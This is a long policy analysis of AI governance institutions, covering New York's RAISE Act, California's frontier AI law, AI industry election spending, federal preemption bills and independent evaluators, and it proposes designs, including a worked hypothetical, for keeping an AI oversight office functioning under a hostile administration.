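New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates the final version to March 27, 2026.

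The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also created a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The office will receive developers' reports of critical safety incidents, generally within 72 hours, and quarterly summaries of the risks that large developers see in using their own models internally. It can also write rules, including new reporting requirements. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department, which has led on cybersecurity regulation, may seek a similar role in AI.

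The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the department charge large developers "pro rata shares" of the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. It does not define what the shares are proportional to, so the department will decide how much the largest company pays.

This design gives developers less leverage than banks have over the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which loses a bank's whole fee when the bank changes its charter. If six developers split a $12 million budget equally, each pays $2 million. If one leaves, the other five pay $2.4 million each and the office still collects $12 million, though the remaining developers would have a stronger reason to complain about its costs. Leaving is also expensive, because a large developer may not deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement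 and paying its share.

The penalty for not filing or paying is weaker. The office can charge $1,000 for each day without a disclosure statement, plus the assessment owed. A full year of these fines comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company in the category. The attorney general may sue for the larger penalties.

A hostile state government could still weaken the office. The state constitution requires an appropriation before the state spends money from its funds, so the legislature can limit the office's spending, as Ohio's does with the Consumers' Counsel, even though the act makes developers cover the office's costs. The office reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor chooses. The act sets no minimum size for the office, so a superintendent who wanted a passive regulator could run it with a handful of people. Some of the office's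 duties are specific enough to be hard to avoid, such as setting up a system for incident reports and producing an annual report from January 2028.

The act gives the power to sue to the attorney general, whom New Yorkers elect separately from the governor. If a governor neglected the office, the attorney general could still read developers' published safety plans and sue over a false statement or a broken commitment. But confidential incident reports go to the office, which only has to "consider" passing them on, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's freedom of information law. An idle office could therefore leave the attorney general without the information needed to bring the most serious cases, and the act does not let private citizens sue. A federal law that overrode the act would remove both offices' powers under it.

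### California: no office to close

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 imposes nearly the same duties on developers but created no new regulator. Companies report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The office has no broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

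Enforcement has no separate budget for a legislature to cut. To stop it, legislators would have to reduce spending on the attorney general or on emergency services, which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes, and voters would notice. Neither office charges AI developers a fee, so the companies have no financial leverage over either.

Neither office exists to do this work, so an attorney general with many other cases could leave the law unenforced without dismissing anyone, and no specialist staff would be there to object. Without a broad power to write rules, the state may also need new legislation when the technology changes. California's law, unlike New York's, protects employees of AI developers who report dangers. If both offices were short of experts, those employees might be the only people able to tell them that a company's published safety plan was false.

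## How AI companies can gain power over their overseers

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections to Congress, which writes the laws and sets the budgets that federal AI oversight bodies depend on. They have also drafted legislation, advised the White House and decided which outsiders may test their unreleased models. The evidence on these efforts is newer and thinner than the evidence on the older cases. The companies have also often worked against one another.

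### Election spending

Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. There were two main networks:

- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors.
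- Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), the OpenAI- and Andreessen-linked groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Their main target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge's total for the two networks is slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of their spending on all the primaries.

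Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in a crowded race, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). His defeat is weak evidence that AI money can remove a legislator the industry opposes, because his supporters outspent his opponents by almost two to one and Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. The defeat also did not affect the RAISE Act, which the governor had signed six months earlier.

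The spending may have had more effect on politicians who were watching. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), the cryptocurrency investor Jacob Eliosoff said he began donating to candidates who took AI risks seriously because he feared that a rich and ruthless group would silence the others. Nobody has measured how many legislators stayed quiet or softened a bill because of the spending.

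The networks became more cautious after the primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, argues that such groups give small sums to near-certain winners to buy or reward loyalty and to improve their success rate. The number of winners a group backed therefore says little about its influence. The closer races are more informative:

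| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
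| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |

Republicans did badly almost everywhere that night and lost both chambers of Congress, so these results do not show how much of the outcome was due to AI money rather than the national swing. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people named other issues, such as the cost of living.

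If the poll is even roughly right, too many people now vote based on AI for the industry to dominate its regulators as Weingast's model describes. Donors appear to have noticed. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's employees revolted, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which drew on their internal messages. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

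Franzen (2026) notes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that from January, Democrats will have more say over spending and can block the president's nominees. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to fear industry money less and to pass a strong AI law within months, although Trump would have to sign it. Pro-regulation groups and donors spent $48 million of their own, by Curi's figures. Some of that money came from Anthropic and its executives, and Anthropic is a regulated company just as OpenAI is. A Congress that Public First helped to elect might write stricter rules and still be more receptive to Anthropic than to its rivals.

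### Federal laws that would override the states

Federal preemption can leave a state overseer powerless without cutting its budget. If Congress overrode the RAISE Act, New York's new office could keep its staff but have nothing left to enforce.

In December 2025, Trump tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the task force would have to persuade judges, but a state that needs the money might back down before a court rules.

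Congress could weaken state AI overseers directly. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though not their use, for three years. A document from Trahan's office said that the bill would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the resulting federal standards. If that is right, New York's attorney general would keep a role, but the state's specialist office would probably lose the duties it was created to perform.

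Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. The sponsors argue that a developer should not have to satisfy many different state laws. That is a reasonable aim, and a strong federal regulator might protect people better than several small state offices, provided it does its job.

In July the two representatives introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. BillTrack50, a service that summarises legislation, reports that the largest developers would have to undergo continuing assessments by licensed "independent verification organizations". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would also give the Commerce Secretary a power that the department's testing centre has never had:

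1. The secretary could issue an emergency order restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
2. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.
3. The developer could then challenge the order in the federal courts in Washington, D.C.
4. Congress would receive every order, plus a report on the use of the power twice a year.

A company that broke an order could owe up to $10 million a day for each violation. States could not impose new catastrophic-risk obligations on developers but could still protect consumers and children. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still argue that this limit does not cover export controls like those imposed on Anthropic in June, because those controls rest on national security.

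The president can fire the secretary at any time. Under a hostile administration, the secretary could decline to issue any orders, and the states would have lost the power to fill the gap with new rules.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had written and been circulating in Congress. The bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and it would have let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model first and defend the decision afterwards, so a dangerous model would not have to stay available during the court case. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, and that the company called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

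This is the clearest case of an AI company trying to shape its overseers' powers. Fannie Mae's lobbyists helped to word one condition in a spending bill, whereas Anthropic drafted a whole bill. But companies often draft bills, and legislators can reject them. Congress has not adopted this one, and its publication gave critics a chance to object first.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want a new federal programme that would assess and monitor AI systems itself, rather than license private overseers to do so. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a September letter, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before its autumn recess, and Congress had passed none of these bills by Election Day.

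### Investors who advise the president

Technology investors have helped set the policy that these bills would write into law. Axios names David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as key architects of the administration's AI agenda. They worked with Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council to push Congress to override state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz's two founders gave a combined $50 million to Leading the Future, which also wants Congress to override those laws.

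No published evidence shows that a company told either man what to recommend, and both could share the companies' goal without being told to. Many people who have built technology companies dislike having fifty sets of state rules, and the president may have chosen these advisers because he already agreed with them.

Elon Musk decided for himself when he had a conflict of interest, but the White House published an ethics waiver for Sacks. A published waiver shows outsiders that the official has an interest, but it also lets him keep working on the matter. The conflict-of-interest law covers only "particular" matters, so it may not stop an official with stakes in many AI businesses from working on lighter regulation for all of them.

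Sacks left his daily role as a policy adviser early in 2026 for the president's outside council on science and technology, but he reportedly still had enough influence in May to persuade Trump to reject a stricter order on model testing. Krishnan, the other adviser, planned to leave by the end of June.

In September, Trump offered the companies a more formal say in their oversight. On the 29th, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he promised to name someone to oversee the accord after consulting the industry. He called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies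 would be "policing each other".

### Evaluators who need the company's permission

An outside evaluator cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer allows it. The developer decides which version the evaluator sees, for how long, and whether the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings or only its answers. It can also require the evaluator to keep some findings confidential. Thorough tests use a lot of computing power, which developers sometimes donate. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has said it takes no payment from developers for evaluations but has accepted free access and computing credits from them.

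Evaluators also hire from AI companies, because few other people know how to test these systems. The conflict of interest that Collin Burns would have faced at CAISI is therefore likely to recur.

None of this proves that evaluators go easy on developers, and a company that withdrew access after a harsh report would attract attention. The risk is greater when the evaluator's business depends on the developer's fees. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI are based on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose.

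The formula used earlier for banks also applies to a private auditor. Suppose one developer provides a third of the auditor's income, and a critical report makes that developer 30 percentage points more likely to hire someone else. The auditor's expected loss from the report is then a tenth of its income. These numbers are invented, but there are only a handful of large developers, so an auditor could easily depend on one client more than the Office of Thrift Supervision depended on Washington Mutual.

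The September accord does not remove this dependence. It has each company partner with an "independent external auditor", who will assess whether the company's internal controls are working. An auditor could find that every control works as designed and still not know whether the model is dangerous. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on December 6 that the companies had agreed to hire these auditors by the end of the month and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

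The FRONTIER Act's licences would help, because an auditor that approved every developer it audited could lose its licence. But a developer could still look for the most lenient licensed auditor. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job, so that a developer could not reward a lenient auditor with more work. The fee scheme is optional, however, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out unless Congress or its customers required it to take part.

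This arrangement differs from the FAA's delegation to Boeing because the auditors would not be the developer's employees. But the FAA kept some engineers who could question Boeing's conclusions. If government testers lose their own access to models, they will have no way to check what a private auditor tells them.

### Companies on different sides

AI companies do not always seek weak oversight. OpenAI has asked policymakers to strengthen and fund CAISSI, although its president was paying for a campaign against state regulation. Anthropic has supported stronger safeguards and circulated a bill that critics found too weak. One company may also use the government against another. Axios reports that Amazon took concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

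The government has also acted against developers, most severely when its export controls led Anthropic to take its best models offline in June. In September Trump opposed regulation more strongly than some of the companies did. He asked on social media when anyone had seen "the Leaders of an Industry call for Regulation" that could bankrupt them, and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. If Congress passed no AI law by the end of 2026, resistance from Trump and Johnson explains that at least as well as lobbying does.

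A company may support an overseer partly out of self-interest. Stigler expected industries to welcome regulation that kept out competitors, but that motive is less likely here because the main duties in the FRONTIER Act would fall on only a handful of the largest developers. A more likely motive is that companies would rather deal with a federal centre that cannot give orders than with state offices that can impose fines. OpenAI could sincerely want a better-funded CAISSI and also hope that it would make state regulation look unnecessary.

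Nobody has produced evidence that an AI company directed the budget of CAISI or any other AI overseer, or had its staff dismissed. The companies may never have tried, since CAISI, with a $10 million appropriation, poses little threat to them. But this lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because CAISI cannot search a developer's files as OFHEO searched Fannie Mae's.

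## Designs that could keep an AI oversight body working under a hostile administration

*Insulating Agencies* (Barkow, 2010) argues that several features of an agency matter as much as a rule that the president can dismiss its head only for a stated cause, when one side of a dispute is much richer than the other. These include the agency's source of money, its officials' qualifications, its ties to other agencies and to the states, and its ability to produce information that politicians cannot ignore. For decades American lawyers had defined an independent agency by the dismissal rule, a focus Barkow thought was misplaced.

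Barkow's argument matters more after *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as probably ruling out job protection for the leaders of a federal AI commission that could sue, issue binding rules or decide claims. Congress can still limit whom a president appoints. The head of the Food and Drug Administration, for example, must have scientific expertise, which leaves a president fewer loyalists to choose from. But Barkow concedes that a president can usually find a qualified person who shares his views. An AI office therefore needs protections that work even when the person running it wants it to fail.

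| Design | Route it blocks | Route it leaves open | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated duties that named plaintiffs can enforce | Closure by the agency's own head | Poor or minimal work | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) |
| Assessments collected by formula | Yearly appropriations; a head who won't ask for money | A new law; a head who won't spend | CFPB; Fannie Mae's regulator since 2008 |
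| Safety separate from promotion | Pressure from managers who want growth | Hostile leaders; a small budget | Minerals Management Service |
| Delegation the agency can revoke | Staff shortages; a company's hold over delegated work | A head who delegates everything | The FAA and Boeing |
| Legal duty to publish | Orders to stay silent | Narrow tests; claims of secrecy | US AI testing centre in 2026 |
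| Parallel bodies | Control by one administration | Preemption; loss of access to models | Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Testing body under the legislature | Presidential control of leaders and staff | The legislature's own cuts | Office of Technology Assessment |
| Funding fixed by popular vote | Cuts to the basic budget | Pressure on rules and appointments | California's privacy agency |

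### Duties that a court can enforce

Judge Jackson could order the CFPB to keep its complaints line because Dodd-Frank explicitly requires one. An AI office would need similarly specific duties, in a law that states what the office must do, by when, and who can sue if it doesn't. A judge can more easily tell whether an office has published, by March 31, test results for every frontier model released in the previous year than whether it has promoted the safe development of AI. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can compel an agency to take only a specific action that the law requires.

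The harder problem is who may sue. The Clean Air Act lets "any person" sue the Environmental Protection Agency for neglecting a mandatory duty, but each plaintiff still needs standing. A duty to publish helps plaintiffs establish it. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court accepted that voters were injured when they could not get information that a law entitled them to. In later cases, courts have asked plaintiffs to show how the missing information harmed them. A statute could therefore name people who would use the test results, such as state regulators, researchers, and hospitals and banks that buy AI systems. Naming them would not guarantee standing, but it would make their injury easier to prove.

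Barkow warns that rights of this kind can backfire. Congress put procedures into the Consumer Product Safety Act to help consumers, but manufacturers benefited instead because they had more money to use them. If every developer could sue over every late report, the office's lawyers would have little time for other work.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the federal testing centre in law. But the tasks Transformer lists for the centre, such as managing voluntary agreements and, in theory, coordinating federal agencies on AI risks, are too vague for a judge to enforce.

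### Money that arrives without a request

An agency gains little by sending its budget request straight to Congress. Barkow notes that the Consumer Product Safety Commission could do this and still went decades without a budget increase. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 1993 to 2001, said Congress constantly threatened to cut the agency's budget if it pursued aggressive rules.

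The CFPB's money came from outside the annual budget, but Dodd-Frank required its director to request it, and Russell Vought, as acting director, refused. A better law would set the total that developers owe, divide it among them by a formula, and make payment due on a fixed date even if no bill arrives, as with income tax. The money would go into an account that the oversight office could spend from without another vote. Among AI laws, New York's RAISE Act comes closest to this design, but it lets the superintendent choose the formula and requires the legislature to approve the spending.

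Funding an agency outside the normal budget may make it easier to abolish, according to a warning Barkow cites from David Lewis, a political scientist who studied how often agencies end. Legislators who cannot cut its funding each year may decide that the agency isn't worth having. The 2025 attack on the CFPB's funding fits this warning, since Republican senators first proposed capping it at zero.

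### Keeping safety apart from promotion

An agency with two goals tends to pursue the one it can measure. Barkow describes research by Eric Biber on the US Forest Service, which had to both sell timber and conserve forests. Timber sales were easier to count and had paying customers, so the agency favoured them. A department that both promotes and oversees AI could have the same problem, because it can count new data centres and jobs but not the accidents that testing prevented.

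The Atomic Energy Commission both developed nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split it by law in 1974 and gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which still exists. The Minerals Management Service was split by a secretary's order, and that split lasted about 15 years. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that Congress should make such a split itself. Separation doesn't protect an agency's leaders, however. Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025.

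A separate office is also not enough if a department can overrule it. Barkow argues that an agency's other protections become meaningless once an executive department can veto its decisions. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as drafted, would take the testing centre out of the standards agency but leave it in the Commerce Department, whose stated mission is economic growth. The Commerce Secretary could still overrule the centre's director.

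### Delegation that survives an idle agency

The draft act would also have the centre license private organisations to audit AI models. Transformer reports that frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The Federation of American Scientists gives a reason for relying on private auditors. It thinks recent Supreme Court rulings, including *Slaughter*, will erode neutral technical work inside government, and that Congress should therefore make sure agencies can still supervise private bodies that do this work.

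Whether delegation helps against a hostile administration depends on what happens when the agency does nothing. If auditors' licences lapse every year, an agency head can stop all audits by not renewing the licences. If licences last until the agency revokes them, audits continue, but bad auditors also keep their licences. The Administrative Procedure Act offers a compromise for licences covering continuing activities by keeping the old licence valid until the agency decides, provided the holder applies for renewal on time.

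The agency also has to keep the ability to do the work itself, as the FAA did for finished aircraft. A rule could reserve a fixed share of an AI office's tests, perhaps one in five, for its own staff. If a hostile head licensed only lenient auditors, the office would at least have its own results to compare with theirs.

### A duty to publish

In June 2026 officials told the US testing centre to stop publishing, and no law prevented this. A statute could require the centre to publish each result within, say, 60 days of finishing a test. The centre could withhold only the kinds of detail listed in the statute, such as instructions for carrying out a cyberattack, and would have to state that it had withheld something. Members of both parties on the relevant committees would receive the full version.

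The statute would also have to list the subjects to be tested. Otherwise an administration could comply with the duty to publish and still drop an awkward subject, as the centre reportedly did with propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Publication could also end the office's access to models, because a developer that hands them over voluntarily may stop if it knows bad results will become public. The duty therefore works best in a body that can demand models.

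### Bodies that answer to someone else

State officials sometimes act when a federal agency won't. Barkow describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission left well-known abusive trading practices in mutual funds alone until New York's attorney general brought a case under state law. The attorney general answered to different voters and did not depend on the commission's budget.

Several bodies can substitute for a federal AI overseer, including the attorneys general of New York and California, the European Commission, nonprofit testers and Britain's AI Security Institute, which kept publishing after the American centre had to stop. But a federal law could override the states, and developers can refuse access to nonprofits and the British institute. Foreign governments also have reasons to stay quiet about an ally's companies.

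Congress could protect the states' role by making preemption conditional, so that state laws come back into force whenever the federal office misses its deadlines. Developers would then have a reason to want a working federal office. None of the main federal proposals is known to include such a condition.

### A testing office under Congress

Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It created the office in 1972 to warn it early about the effects of new technology, partly because members were tired of relying on the president's experts. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board. The board chose the director for a term of up to six years and could dismiss him, and the president had no say in either decision.

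The office produced about 750 studies and other papers over more than two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. AIP's *On the Edge* (1995) reported that by March 1995, Senator Connie Mack, the Florida Republican who chaired the subcommittee that funded Congress's own offices, intended to end the office's funding. Houghton (1995), in *In Memoriam*, told the House that the office would close on September 29.

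Republicans had just taken control of Congress and wanted to show that they would cut their own institutions too. Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee, said that the office had "done a good job" but that other agencies did the same work. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, tried to move it into the Congressional Research Service with about a third less money, but failed.

Older complaints had weakened the office's support. Some of its studies took so long that Congress voted before they appeared. Conservatives also accused it of bias, especially over its criticism of Ronald Reagan's missile defence plan. A 1984 Heritage Foundation paper generally praised the office's quality controls but argued that some staff had set out to discredit the plan. Representative Rush Holt, a Democrat, later replied that the office had been right that the technology would not work as its supporters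 claimed. A body that tests AI models will also produce findings that a party or a president dislikes.

Nothing in this history shows that a regulated company wanted the Office of Technology Assessment closed. The office was small, few voters knew of it, and one spending bill paid for it. Its board, evenly divided between the parties, could answer accusations of bias, but the majority party still wrote the budget. Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the office, so it still exists in law, with no staff or money. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final bill left the money out.

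A bipartisan bill released on October 29, 2026 (Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026) would revive Congress's Office of Technology Assessment to help lawmakers confront AI and other advances (Will, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that members' demand for the office's work would keep it alive, because members who bring their questions early and get useful answers will come back. That seems right about 1995, when Congress stopped funding the office, but an office that depends on members' goodwill may also avoid questions that would annoy them.

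The old model would need changes to work for AI. The 1972 act forbade the office to run laboratories or test facilities, so it could have studied other people's tests but not run its own. It also could not give orders. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give the power to execute laws to an official whom it can remove. A new congressional office could test models and publish the results, and a president could not order it to stop, but someone else would have to act on its findings.

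There is also a case for building on an existing agency. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a technology office in 2019 and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. GAO is larger and better known than the old office was, so ending its technology work would attract more attention than closing the old office did.

### Funding fixed by voters: California's privacy agency

California voters created a separate privacy regulator, now called CalPrivacy, in 2020 by approving Proposition 24 with about 56 percent of the vote. Its sponsors had withdrawn an earlier ballot measure in 2018 in return for a privacy law that the attorney general alone would enforce. CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency*, a business group's account, complains that Proposition 24 undid that deal.

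The *California Privacy Rights Act* (2020), a ballot measure, gave California's privacy agency $5 million for its first year and $10 million for each later year, adjusted for the cost of living (California Civil Code, section 1798.199.95). The legislature doesn't have to vote for this money again. It can amend the act only in ways that further the act's purpose, so it would probably have to ask the voters before cutting the funding. The act also divides control over appointments to the agency's five-member board. The governor appoints two members, and the attorney general, a Senate committee and the Assembly speaker appoint one each.

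Voters protected the agency's basic budget but not increases to it. The state reserves 95 percent of the agency's fines for its work, but according to the California Department of Finance, that money is available only when the legislature appropriates it. After a 2023 law required the agency to build a system for deleting people's data from brokers' files, it had to request $2.477 million in extra spending authority for 2025–26, as its *Data Broker Deletion Request Opt-Out Platform* shows.

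Companies have therefore fought the agency over its rules. The California Chamber of Commerce sued because the agency had finished its first set late, and in June 2023 a judge delayed enforcement until the following March. An appeals court reversed that decision in February 2024. In 2025 the board narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions after businesses, legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom objected. The board may have yielded to pressure, or the draft may have been too broad. The agency continued its enforcement and fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million that September.

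The privacy agency's record is weak evidence about hostile administrations, because it is short and no California government has yet tried to close the agency. But it does show that an agency can keep its funding and still yield to pressure. Ballot measures are also not available everywhere, since the United States has no national referendum and New York does not let citizens put laws on the ballot. Companies can use them too. On the day Californians approved the privacy agency, they also approved Proposition 22, on which Uber, Lyft and other firms had spent about $200 million to avoid treating their drivers as employees.

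### An invented office under four attacks

Suppose a federal AI testing office collects $20 million a year from five developers in proportion to their revenue. It employs 80 people at $150,000 each, which costs $12 million, and spends the other $8 million on computing and contracts. The law requires 12 test reports a year. Each takes four people a full year, so the reports need 48 of the 80 staff.

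Developer A, the largest payer, leaves the jurisdiction. If each company owed a fixed sum, the office would have $12 million left, enough for salaries but not for any computing. If the law fixes the total instead, the formula divides the same $20 million among the others:

| Developer | Share of revenue | Usual bill | Bill after A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $8.0 million | none |
| B | 25% | $5.0 million | $8.3 million |
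| C | 15% | $3.0 million | $5.0 million |
| D | 12% | $2.4 million | $4.0 million |
| E | 8% | $1.6 million | $2.7 million |

If A leaves, the other four companies' bills rise by two-thirds, which gives them a reason to lobby for a smaller office. The law could limit this by capping increases at 25 percent a year. The office would then collect $15 million in the first year, $18.75 million in the second and $20 million in the third, and a reserve of $6.25 million would cover the gap. Since A's departure would no longer cut the office's budget, the threat to leave, which worked for banks, would lose its force. But the office could no longer test A's models, and only a parallel body where A still does business, such as the European Commission, could make up for that.

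Next, the president appoints a head who refuses to collect the office's funding. Under a law like the CFPB's, income falls to zero, and the $6.25 million reserve lasts less than four months. If payment is due automatically, the $20 million still arrives each year. The head can still refuse to spend it, and after two years the account would hold $40 million and the office might have tested nothing. The dated duties then matter, because a plaintiff can show that 24 reports are missing and that the office has plenty of money. Congress could take the unspent balance, but only by passing a law.

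The head then dismisses nine-tenths of the staff, leaving eight people who can produce two reports a year. A court could block the dismissals because they make ten required reports impossible, but that reasoning would protect only the 48 people needed for the reports, not the 32 who investigate incidents and supervise auditors. Licensed auditors would keep working, with almost nobody checking them. Dismissing 72 people would also free $10.8 million a year, which a later head could use to hire again if the money stays in the account. Meanwhile, some of the dismissed testers might join a state office, a nonprofit or a congressional office and keep using their skills.

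Finally, the administration bans publication. Suppose the law requires the office to publish its 12 reports but lets its head withhold details of dangerous cyber skills, which three of the reports describe. The office must still publish the other nine, and a court can order their release. If the office has no duty to publish, all 12 stay secret unless someone leaks them. Separating the office from the Commerce Department would not help, since the order comes from the White House. A congressional office or a foreign institute could publish its own results on the same models if the developers let it test them.

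A hostile administration would probably try several of these at once, and courts are slow. The CFPB's employees got their first injunction 47 days after filing suit, long enough for a developer to release a new model. Automatic payment and parallel testers need no court order, so they would matter more in the first weeks than their modest legal effect suggests.

### The case against insulation

Protections that stop a hostile president from weakening an office also stop a sensible one from correcting it. Suppose that developer A's former employees run the invented office and its tests happen to suit A's models. Guaranteed funding and fixed duties would keep that arrangement in place. Even an honest office could make mistakes. A law written in 2026 could require tests that are useless by 2029, or testers could exaggerate a danger and keep a valuable medical tool off the market. The protections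 would prevent a president from fixing these problems even if voters had elected him to do so.

Barkow accepts part of the objection. She writes that protecting an agency from powerful companies means accountability "has to be sacrificed or tempered", but she thinks elected officials can still oversee what the agency does. An agency's structure may also not have the effects its designers expect. *Agency Design and Political Control* (2016) questions the standard view that legislators can keep agencies responsive by choosing their structure. Metzger (2011), in *Designing Agency Independence*, thought the Dodd-Frank Act offered an unusual chance to test such theories. The CFPB, which the act created, has had a mixed record since then.

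Bagley (2010), in *Agency Hygiene*, argues that Barkow's designs help a legislature that is creating an agency but don't explain what to do with one that companies already control. Congress rarely rebuilds such agencies, because few voters care and the companies care a great deal. He adds that capture is hard to recognise. For example, the federal pipeline regulator had looked weak for years, but it might have lacked money or legal power, and industry might have been influencing state regulators instead.

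Bagley proposed a permanent body inside the executive branch to investigate capture across the government, with procedures that push Congress to act on its reports. GAO usually works at the request of congressional committees, whose members may be contributing to the capture, and inspectors general mostly look for fraud and waste. Bagley's design would protect better against companies than against a hostile administration, which could dismiss the investigators, as Trump dismissed 19 inspectors general in 2025. An AI office would be safer inside GAO, despite GAO's ties to Congress.

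Scheduled review is the most common response to the danger of entrenchment. Under a sunset clause, the office closes on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so opponents can close it just by delaying renewal. The FDA's drug fees also lapse unless renewed. A safer rule would have outside experts review the office every four years and require both chambers to vote on their recommendations by a deadline, with the office continuing if they fail to vote. An office that made mistakes would still face a regular public challenge, but its opponents would need a majority to close it.

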